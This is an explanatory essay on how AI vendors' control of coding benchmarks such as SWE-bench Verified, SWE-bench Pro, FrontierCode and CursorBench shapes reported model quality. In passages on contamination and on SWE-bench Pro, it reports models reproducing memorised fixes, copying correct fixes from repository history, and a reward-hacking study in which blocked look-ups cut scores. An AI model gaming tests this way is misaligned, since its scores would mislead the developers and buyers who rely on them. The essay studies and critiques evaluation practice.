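# How vendor-controlled evaluations come to define the measured quality of AI products

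## What is a vendor-controlled evaluation?

A vendor-controlled evaluation is a test of AI systems in which a company with a product at stake controls the tasks, scoring, execution or reporting. A vendor is any company that sells an AI model or a product built on one. Vendors publish test scores when they release a product, and buyers, journalists and rival companies use them to rank products. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds the condition that a community of researchers must have adopted the tasks as a shared framework.

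A first-party score is one that the product's maker reports, and a third-party score is one that somebody else produces. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". But vendors often control only some steps of a test and leave the others to outsiders.

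### How a score is made

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, uses an invented bug as a test task: a login page lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that in coding benchmarks based on real bugs, the model receives roughly what a maintainer of the software would see, which is the code before the repair and the text of the bug report.

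A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and time limits and collects its answers. Many engineers call the part that supplies the tools a scaffold. The model uses the harness to open the login code, search for the faulty check, edit it and perhaps run the program. When the model stops, the harness saves its edits and passes them to the grader.

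The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes. For the login fault, two small programs do most of the grading. One submits an empty password, the other submits no password value, and the repaired page must reject both. Benchmarks that draw on real bugs add a second group of checks, which passed before the repair and must still pass after it, to catch repairs that break other parts of the site. An answer must pass both groups. The model sees neither, as OpenAI explains about the coding benchmark it adapted. The result is only a pass or fail. Clumsy code can pass, and so can code with a new bug that no check covers. Anthropic's example therefore adds a second language model to judge the code against written criteria.

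The score also depends on how many attempts the tester allows and how many must succeed. The same model may repair the login page on one run and fail on the next. Suppose it succeeds in three runs out of four. If the tester counts only first attempts (pass@1), its expected score on this task is 75%. If the tester allows three attempts and requires only one to succeed (pass@3), the score rises to 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. If all three must succeed (pass^3), it falls to 0.75³, or about 42%. All three figures accurately describe the same model on the same task. Anthropic recommends the lenient count for tools where one success is enough and the strict count for products that customers expect to work every time.

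The final score is usually an average over all the tasks, and often over repeated runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects others' results, runs most models sixteen times on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. It measured 55%, give or take 3 points, for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024, while the reported figure was 65%. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings, such as the wording of the prompt, which testers often leave out of their reports. In a later review of testing practice, Epoch found that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match independent runs, so this gap is not typical of the benchmark.

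Coding scores depend more on how the test is run. In the same review, changing only the harness shifted GPT-5's result by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15%. The grader can affect scores even more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher at the company then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had a random element nobody could reproduce. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. The faults were real, but a vendor has more reason to look for faults that lower its score than for faults that raise it.

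### Six points of control

Imagine a company called Larch that sells a coding assistant. It could hold control of a test at any of six points.

1. Writing the tasks. Larch's engineers write 300 of them, nearly all in the two programming languages that its assistant handles best.
2. Funding the tasks. Larch pays a university group to write them, under a contract that lets it see the questions early.
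3. Running the test. Larch puts its own assistant in a harness that its staff have tuned for months, and a rival's model in a default one.
4. Grading. Larch uses a language model as grader and tells it to reward brief answers, which its assistant tends to give.
5. Choosing which results to publish. Larch tries eleven benchmarks and puts the four it won in the launch announcement.
6. Revising or retiring the test. A rival overtakes Larch in spring. In summer Larch brings out version 2, with new tasks, and stops reporting version 1.

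Larch could have done all of this in good faith. Its customers may work in those two languages, and version 1 may have become too easy to be informative.

Larch doesn't have to own the benchmark. It can download a university's test, run it in its own harness and publish the result only if it likes it, which gives it control over the third and fifth points. The set of tasks can also change when a vendor runs the test. According to Epoch AI's review, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug fixes, when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of trouble with its infrastructure. OpenAI helped make that benchmark, but outsiders run it too. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes results on 484 of the tasks, in a harness Epoch chose. A third-party score can therefore still rest on tasks that a vendor selected. Control is most concentrated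 where one vendor owns both the tool and the test, as with the coding tool Cursor and its CursorBench.

Outsiders can check some of the six points more easily than others. Stanford HAI's brief divides the life of a benchmark into design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement. It lists fourteen criteria for design, three for maintenance and none for retirement, because nobody can score retirement while a benchmark is still in use. A vendor can therefore replace its test at a convenient moment without violating any of the listed criteria.

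### Internal and published, offline and online

Vendors constantly run internal evaluations to guide the development and release of their products, and outsiders never see most of the results. Anthropic first developed its coding product Claude Code using feedback from staff and users, then added tests for narrow behaviours such as concision and file editing, and later for over-engineering. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), who work at Google, explain that engineers want such narrow tests because they are easier to act on. They describe teams that run a large public benchmark and see the combined score move by a few points without knowing why.

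Published evaluations influence buyers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency about its draft guidance, lists procurement among the decisions that evaluation reports inform.

A vendor can use the same test both internally and in public. OpenAI reworked an academic coding benchmark because it wanted a more reliable test for its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tracks severe risks from its own models. The reworked version, SWE-bench Verified, also became a public benchmark. When a vendor uses one test in both ways, its engineers may spend months improving the product on the same tasks whose score it later announces. Such a test is especially prone to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it.

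All the tests described so far are offline evaluations, which use stored tasks instead of live users. An online evaluation measures how live users respond, often by giving different users different versions of the product, a method known as an A/B test. Anthropic's guide compares the two approaches. A team can run an offline test after every code change without risk to customers, but the result gives false confidence if the tasks do not resemble real use. An A/B test measures what people actually do, such as whether they finish a task or come back the next week, but it takes days or weeks, needs a lot of traffic and covers only changes that the company has deployed to users. Outsiders can repeat an offline test if they have a copy of the tasks, but they cannot repeat a company's A/B test because the company controls the traffic.

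### Why buyers lean on scores

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can inspect an office chair before paying, but a diner has to eat a restaurant meal to judge it. This makes the meal an "experience good", a term that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces to Nelson's work of 1970. Some purchases, such as a car repair or a medical procedure, may be hard for the customer to judge even afterwards. Akerlof argued, also in 1970, that buyers who cannot tell good products from bad offer an average price, which drives the sellers of good products out of the market.

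AI tools can be hard to judge even after months of use. In a survey report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recalls that developers in its early-2025 experiment took 19% longer with AI tools and overestimated the tools' effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The slowdown is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated time savings of 18% for developers who returned for a second experiment and 4% for new recruits, and thought even these figures were probably too low because many people now refuse to work without AI. The misjudgement still matters to buyers, though the evidence for it comes from sixteen developers. If experienced programmers can misjudge how a tool affects their own work, a purchasing manager with a two-week trial is unlikely to judge it better.

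When people lack information about the quality of AI systems, relying on a score can be sensible even if the score is incomplete. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small artificial market where participants could delegate decisions, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common. The researchers then showed some participants each system's accuracy but hid a second component of its quality. This improved participants' choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems.

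But the experimenters had set those labels, and in a real market the seller often writes them. Erlei and colleagues point out that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks and under-report limitations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that if any seller can write a datasheet for a dataset at the same cost, buyers learn nothing from it, but that an audit that makes false claims expensive makes the datasheet informative. By the same reasoning, first-party scores inform a buyer to the extent that somebody could catch a misleading one.

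### Whether a score measures what its name promises

A score is valid if it reflects the quality it is named after. A tester can run a benchmark and add up the results without error and still produce an invalid score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses the benchmark GSM8K as an illustration. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are word problems from school mathematics, and the grader checks for an exact match with the right answer. Skill at the word problems is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one cares about. A proxy can overstate that quality for ordinary reasons. The paper gives the example of an exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with, which means a good mark does not predict how a model will cope with large ones. A score can also understate a model's ability.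 Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from the proceedings of academic conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Weak validity is therefore not limited to vendors' evaluations. Automation is part of the cause. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that automatic grading draws testers towards whatever a machine can score easily.

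Contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data, also damages validity. If a model remembers the published fix for a bug, its score counts that memory as skill. Brand and Denain rate the risk as high for SWE-bench Verified because the code and bug reports are public and developers train on such material. The usual defence is a private test set, whose tasks are kept secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

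### Why vendors build tests at all

One good reason for a vendor to write its own test is that it sees how its product fails, through support complaints and bug reports. Anthropic advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures like these, which few outsiders have access to. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

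Money is another reason. A serious test of legal or medical work needs lawyers or doctors to write the tasks and check the grading, and the International Network says third-party evaluators are often short of resources.

Vendors can also keep tasks private, but this is less of an advantage than it looks. Anyone who tests a model on somebody else's servers, including a vendor testing a rival's model, has to send the questions there, and Epoch notes that evaluators may avoid a developer's own service for private benchmarks on security grounds. Public bodies can keep tasks private too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has launched a programme that tests models on previously unseen data. When a vendor keeps its tasks secret, it protects them from being used in training, but it also prevents outsiders from reading them, finding a grader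 that rejects "96.12", or noticing that nearly all of them are in the vendor's two best languages.

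## How does one company's test become the common measure?

A vendor's test becomes a common measure when people who have no control over it start to rely on it. Usually the vendor publishes a score at a product launch. Rivals then publish theirs, trackers and journalists copy the scores into tables, buyers use the tables to decide what to try, and engineers at all these companies work to raise their scores. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes that OpenAI adapted, became a standard figure in launches within about a year. OpenAI withdrew its support for the test eighteen months after publishing it.

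### OpenAI takes over an academic test

Academic researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, building its tasks from bug reports and fixes in twelve open-source Python projects. By August 2024, the best system on its leaderboard solved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI suspected that faulty tasks explained part of the shortfall. In one such task, a user had reported that a setting called "copy" in the machine-learning library scikit-learn did nothing. The hidden test accepted a fix only if it produced an exact warning message, which the maintainers had worked out in a discussion that the model was not given.

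OpenAI worked with 93 developers to find such faults. Three of them read each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI dropped any task in which even one reader found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks, built a new harness with SWE-bench's creators, and announced that the new set, SWE-bench Verified, superseded the old one. Its own model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, up from 16% of the original.

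OpenAI's score doubled after it edited the test, which makes it reasonable to suspect that it simply removed hard tasks. OpenAI tried to address this suspicion using the developers' estimates of how long each repair would take an experienced engineer. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest bands. Removing hard tasks alone would not have raised scores within a band, so the increase suggests that the screening mainly removed tasks nobody could have passed.

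Skill at software tasks was then a key part of the "Medium" risk level for models acting autonomously in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a faulty test could lead OpenAI to underestimate that skill. Correcting the test made the risk estimate more cautious and also made the product look better, so it's hard to fault OpenAI for doing it.

### Rivals, trackers and the press

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that eleven AI developers mentioned in their launch announcements during 2025. It ranks the benchmarks by a mix of how many developers and how many releases used each one. SWE-bench Verified came seventh out of 231. Among closed models, which customers can use but not download, it came fourth. It came fifth among Chinese developers and also among Western developers.

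These companies ran slightly different sets of tasks. OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic tested its later models on all 500. The effect on scores is probably small. Epoch calculates that leaving out the 16 tasks it skips would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on the SWE-bench team's leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Companies rarely explain their choice of benchmarks, so we can only infer why Anthropic or Alibaba would report a score on a test that OpenAI put together. Baack and colleagues draw on earlier scholarship that treats benchmarks as a form of social pressure on developers to conform to a shared ranking. Once most launch tables have a row for SWE-bench Verified, readers will suspect that a company leaving it out did badly, so reporting a mediocre score may do the company less harm than reporting none.

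Trackers strengthen that expectation by putting companies side by side, whether or not they wanted to be compared. The press makes the same comparisons faster. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* listed its coding scores next to those of GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accurately called the benchmarks "widely used", which gives the next company another reason to use them.

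### What buyers and engineers do with the number

The evidence on buyers is thinner. In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used benchmarks at work (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used scores to compare models, and a low score could rule a model out, but a high score rarely settled the choice. Several people in product and policy jobs thought public tests were too far from their own tasks and were building their own. One software developer had never seen anyone make a critical decision, such as whether to launch, because of a benchmark.

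These interviews are more than two years old, and the people in them build, study or choose models, but none worked in purchasing. Newer accounts of buyers come from the vendors, who will naturally pick customers who were pleased. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) describes how an executive at Cognition has tried nearly every Claude model in Devin, the coding agent Cognition sells. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the payments company Stripe tried Fable 5 on 50 million lines of its own code before the launch. Still, both cases fit the interviews, in that a large buyer with engineers to spare runs its own trial before it trusts a model. A small firm without such engineers has less to go on besides the tables.

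A score can have a lot of influence even if buyers use it only as a filter. Suppose a firm considers twelve coding assistants but carefully tests only the three with the best published scores. It will never find out whether the fifth-ranked one would have suited it better. An adequate score on the expected tests may therefore help a vendor more than the top score on an obscure one.

Benchmark scores have a more direct effect inside the companies, where they shape the product before buyers respond to them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, explains that developers may run benchmarks throughout a model's development because the tests seem cheap and quick. One research scientist told Hardy and colleagues that when a score drops, people hunt for the mistake, undo changes, and sometimes work late to get a corrected version of the model in before release. A research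 engineer in the same study called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project.

### OpenAI withdraws the test

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

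Most of these faults resembled the ones OpenAI had tried to remove in 2024. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the checks required some detail of the repair that the bug report did not ask for. One task required a function named "get_annotation", which its description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the checks covered extra features. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one fault but tested the repair of three.

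The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks audited, on which a strong model had trouble and where one would expect more faults. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate of the whole set at 5–10%. Some outside evidence supports OpenAI's more pessimistic view. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect tasks for flaws. It flagged both of the examples above without access to OpenAI's post. When people checked 25 of the major flaws it reported in SWE-bench Verified, they fully confirmed 92% of them. Removing the flagged tasks raised models' average score by 9.9%.

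The other problem was contamination, which OpenAI had already thought likely in 2024. OpenAI now used GPT-5 to probe three models in up to fifteen turns per task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix and its line numbers from only the task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the task description. OpenAI selected these examples and did not report how often each model reproduced a fix, but they show that all three had been exposed to at least some of the answers.

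Faulty checks favor models that have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model wrote in its working notes that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen the actual fix would have had little reason to include it. Once models can solve nearly all the fair tasks, most of the remaining points come from tasks like this one, so models that have memorized more of the answers score higher.

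DataNorth lists a later score, Anthropic's figure of 95.0% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified. If Anthropic ran all 500 tasks, the model failed about 25, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. It may have remembered the repairs, or it may have guessed well and the reviewers were too pessimistic, but we can't tell which from the score.

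OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too. The company had certified the benchmark in 2024 and condemned it in 2026, while selling products that the benchmark ranked. It had good reasons both times, but no outside body had to agree, and it could have published its audit six months earlier or later. Withdrawing its endorsement did not stop others from using the test, which anyone can download. Anthropic was still reporting the score in June 2026, and Epoch AI kept running the test under the label "Flawed".

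### The recommended successor

OpenAI told developers to report SWE-bench Pro instead. That benchmark belongs to Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests. In June 2025 Meta, whose AI models the benchmark ranks, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale. None of the audits described below found signs that Meta had influenced the tasks.

SWE-bench Pro looked like an improvement. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages. Scale Labs' benchmark page reported scores of 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, when most leading models scored above 70% on the older test. OpenAI tested models for memorised fixes and found fewer and milder cases than on the older test, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Trackers also adopted the benchmark, including the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, which added it to its public dashboard. CAIS's *Evaluating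 AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says one reason was that developers were already switching.

A day after OpenAI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong. It reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, which most often found checks so lenient that they barely tested the requested feature. Months later Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, reviewed SWE-bench Pro's verdicts on a sample of attempts. About a third were wrong, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*.

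On 8 July 2026 OpenAI retracted its recommendation of the benchmark, less than five months after making it, and named no replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review in which an automatic filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

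By then the best score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers' main complaint about roughly a quarter of all the tasks was a problem other than a lenient check, such as a hidden requirement or a misleading description. A solver that neither cheated nor got lucky would therefore score around 75% at most. Luck and good guesses about a maintainer's habits can explain part of the gap between that and the best score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models also copied the correct fix from the project's stored history of changes.

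The timing of the retraction suited OpenAI. In the June scores that The Decoder published, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80.3%. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same week as the retraction. A company that trails on a test has a motive to look for faults in it. The faults were real, since an individual with no evident stake and a company with a competing test had both found serious problems before OpenAI did. OpenAI's interest may help explain the timing of its audit, but it does not make the audit wrong.

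Replacing one test in an index can also change which product ranks higher. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI products, replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 points to 76. It overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73, and came within a point of Claude Code running Fable 5. None of these products had improved, but Codex had scored only 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests.

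### Most tests never become common

SWE-bench Verified is unusual. Of the 231 benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found in 2025's launch announcements, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Even the most popular, a set of problems from the 2025 round of the American school mathematics competition AIME, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%. The researchers counted only launch posts and press releases, not the longer technical documents, so the companies may well have had more benchmarks in common than their announcements show.

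These counts show who highlights a test but not who owns it. A benchmark that only Google mentions may come from a university, and one that everybody mentions may come from OpenAI. Across the collection, 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the gap was wider, at 49.3% to 33.0%.

When a vendor publishes a test, usually nobody else adopts it. Baack and colleagues conclude that vendors mostly use the benchmarks they highlight as flexible material for a story of progress. That seems right for the many tests that are rarely used. A test that appears in one launch and never again can make a product look good for a week, but it can hardly become the standard for judging rivals.

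A vendor may find it easier to take over a trusted test than to win trust for a new one. AIME and HMMT, both in the top fifteen, are competitions for school students, and their organizers have nothing to sell. MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two popular sets of exam questions, came largely out of universities. OpenAI has three tests in the top fifteen. It wrote one from scratch, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MMMLU (a translation of MMLU), rework academic tests that rivals already used.

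It also helps if rivals can run the test without asking permission. OpenAI released the tasks, the developers' annotations and the harness together, so Anthropic could produce a score without sending its model to a competitor. Grading was automatic and gave a single number. The task was easy to explain because most readers of a launch post know what a bug is. A test on which the best model gets 33% also gives every company a chance to announce a record, probably several times.

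Being public, automatic and hard doesn't guarantee that a benchmark will be widely adopted, because plenty of forgotten benchmarks have the same features. Company size is probably part of the explanation. A test that OpenAI uses in its own launches has an audience from the first day, and once a few rivals adopt it, the rest have a reason to follow. Popularity also varies by type of model. LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, was the most popular benchmark for models that anyone can download but only the fourteenth most popular for closed ones. Companies that use the same test don't always agree on what it measures. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench presented it as a test of coding. Others listed it under reasoning, and one xAI release listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

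### FrontierCode

SWE-bench and its descendants check whether a repair works, but a working repair may still be unwanted. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic checks, as if deciding whether to add them to the real software. They would have rejected many of the repairs.

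Cognition built a benchmark around that decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers also set the marking scheme. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse outright any change that failed one, and such a solution scores zero. A solution that passes every blocker earns weighted marks for further qualities such as style and readability. Ordinary tests do part of the grading, and a language model judges whether the code is well written. If the AI has written its own tests, the harness runs them on the unrepaired program, where they should fail.

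One FrontierCode task requires the AI to write a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest another way. A user would see the same text, but the solution fails because if somebody later changes where the function sends its output, only the first line will go to the new destination. Many experienced programmers would agree, but some would ask for the change in a comment and accept the rest of the code. The benchmark depends on many such judgements.

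On the 50 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 came first at launch with 13.4%, and GPT-5.5 got 6.3%. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on other leading benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily check that figure, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. It offers to run the test for any developer, but a rival can get a score only from Cognition.

Like Cursor with its CursorBench, Cognition sells a coding tool, Devin, and owns a coding test, FrontierCode. It also trains its own models for software engineering and is a customer of Anthropic. Anthropic's customer story presents Silas Alberti, a Cognition executive who co-wrote FrontierCode, as willing to leave Fable 5 working overnight. A company that builds its product on other firms' models loses money if it ranks them wrongly. This is a reason to trust Cognition's comparison of Claude with GPT, but a much weaker one when Cognition's own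 models are in the table.

FrontierCode spread quickly after Cognition published it on 8 June 2026. Anthropic cited it the same month when launching Fable 5, which scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks. Epoch AI's tracker lists the next version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, with the label "Not enough info". Cognition released version 2.0 in October. A month later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, advertising it in *Claude Fable 5.2* as "setting a new bar in coding". The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a FrontierCode score of 49.1%, higher than that of any other model in its comparison. Cognition had revised the benchmark between the two launches, so the rise from 29.3% does not measure progress on a fixed set of tasks.

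## What happens when the seller of a product also owns its test? The case of CursorBench

Cursor sells a coding tool that lets customers choose between models Cursor trains itself and models from Anthropic, Google and other developers. It compares its suppliers' models with each other and with its own on CursorBench, a private benchmark. Cursor writes the tasks, runs every model in its own harness, decides how to grade the answers and publishes the ranking. Cognition's FrontierCode works in a similar way, but Cursor has left a fuller record. It published scores on five versions of its test during 2026, and the company changed owners partway through.

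### From a developer's request to a test task

Cursor's engineers use Cursor to write their own software. When one of them asks the AI for a change and adds the result to the company's code, a tool called Cursor Blame can later trace the new lines back to the request. Cursor can then pair the request, in the developer's own words, with a solution the team accepted, as Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*. To test a model, Cursor sets up the codebase, passes on the request and lets the model work as it would for a customer.

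Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a shortened example. A program was meant to try a job up to three times. A developer complained that the program still reported failure after the second and third attempts had succeeded, pointed to some lines of code and the logs, and asked for a fix. The fault came from a build tool, not the program's logic. The tool translates the code into an older form before it runs, and it had introduced a bug that kept the error from an early attempt and raised it again later. The logs also contained unrelated warnings that could mislead the model.

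CursorBench tasks typically require large code changes but come with short requests. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages. The median request is 390 characters long, while task descriptions in public benchmarks are 1,185 to 3,055 characters long.

Short requests are realistic but hard to grade with fixed checks, because they allow several good solutions. Cursor therefore uses what Jain calls agentic graders, AI agents that judge the result. It runs the tasks several times and averages the results. The company also evaluates code quality and how a model interacts with the developer, but the public leaderboard ranks models by correctness and also lists their cost, the number of tokens (units of text a model processes) they used and the number of steps they took.

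Cursor renews the tasks in CursorBench every few months because customers keep giving its product bigger jobs. It also compares the benchmark results with online evaluations. In one experiment on live traffic, Cursor removed the tool that searches code by meaning and found that the removal mattered most when developers asked questions about large codebases.

### Cursor's argument and what outsiders can check

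Jain argues that public coding benchmarks no longer separate models that developers find very different. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%. Most public tasks are bug fixes, and Terminal-Bench, a popular test of agents that work through a command line, includes puzzles such as finding the best chess move. Public benchmarks also tend to reject valid solutions, unless their tasks spell out requirements that a real developer would leave unsaid. The answers are on the internet, where models can learn them in training or look them up during the test. In a study that Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor blocked such look-ups on SWE-bench Pro. The score of its own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the study's largest drop on that test.

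Most of this criticism is sound, but a private test could avoid all these faults and still measure quality poorly. Cursor also claims that its rankings agree more closely with developers' experience than public rankings do. Jain supports this with a chart, but the accompanying text gives no figure for the strength of the agreement. Cursor measures developers' experience by combining signals about the agent's output and how people interact with it, but doesn't say which signals it uses or how it weights them.

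Even if the claim is true, it applies to people who use Cursor. They are the right group for a firm choosing a model to use in Cursor, but a less suitable one for a firm that plans to run Claude in Anthropic's own coding tool, which has a different harness.

Customers can partly check the ranking by giving the same job to several models in Cursor and comparing the results. Anyone can compare successive leaderboards and read the changelog, which lists the kinds of task that Cursor added. But outsiders can't see the graders' instructions, the data from live users, or more than a couple of sample tasks. The leaderboard also doesn't show the number of tasks or a margin of error, although Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful.

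Cursor also watches this benchmark while training its models. The technical report charts Composer 2's rising results on CursorBench tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the ones it does well. The rising results don't mean that Cursor trained the model on the test tasks, but the training imitated Cursor sessions and used the same harness as the test, so Composer had practice that other companies' models may not have had.

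The scores on version 3.0 give some idea of how much this helped. Composer 2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It scored 61.3% on CursorBench against Kimi's 36.0%, a gain of 25.3 points, but gained only 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual in the same harness. The gain was larger on CursorBench largely because that test spreads models further apart, as Cursor says it does. Claude Opus 4.6 also beat Kimi by much more on CursorBench (22.2 points) than on the public test (10.7). Composer 2 may still have some advantage on Cursor's own test, because it finished 3.1 points ahead of Opus 4.6 there and 2.1 points behind it on SWE-bench Multilingual.

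### Composer 2.5 drops from 63% to 28%

Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on version 3.1, according to the leaderboard that Cursor (2026) published after the release of Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.8% at its highest effort setting, which makes the model work longest on each task, and between 48.3% and 61.6% at lower settings. The average task cost $0.55 with Composer and $11.02 with Opus at the highest setting.

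Others soon repeated Cursor's number. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* put the result in its headline, citing CursorBench and SWE-bench Multilingual. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reported that Composer came third, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on several independent coding tests, but came out ahead on CursorBench when every model used its default settings. Epoch AI includes CursorBench in its tracker and states that it takes the scores from Cursor's leaderboard, but a reader who finds Composer's score there may still think a third party measured it.

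On version 4.0, the same model scored 27.7%, which put it 73rd out of 81 entries. (Most models have several entries, one for each effort setting.) Composer 2.5 is the only model on both the 3.1 and 4.0 leaderboards, so its two scores alone can't show whether other models would have fallen as far. The drop therefore doesn't establish that Cursor had tuned Composer to the old tasks. Version 3.2, which Cursor published in between, shares models with both.

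| Model and effort setting | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | 56.1% | 27.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, High | – | 56.9% | 30.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, Max | – | 70.0% | 46.6% | – |
| Grok 4.6, Extra High | – | 70.8% | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| Grok 4.7, Extra High | – | – | 46.3% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Max | – | – | 57.8% | 58.1% |

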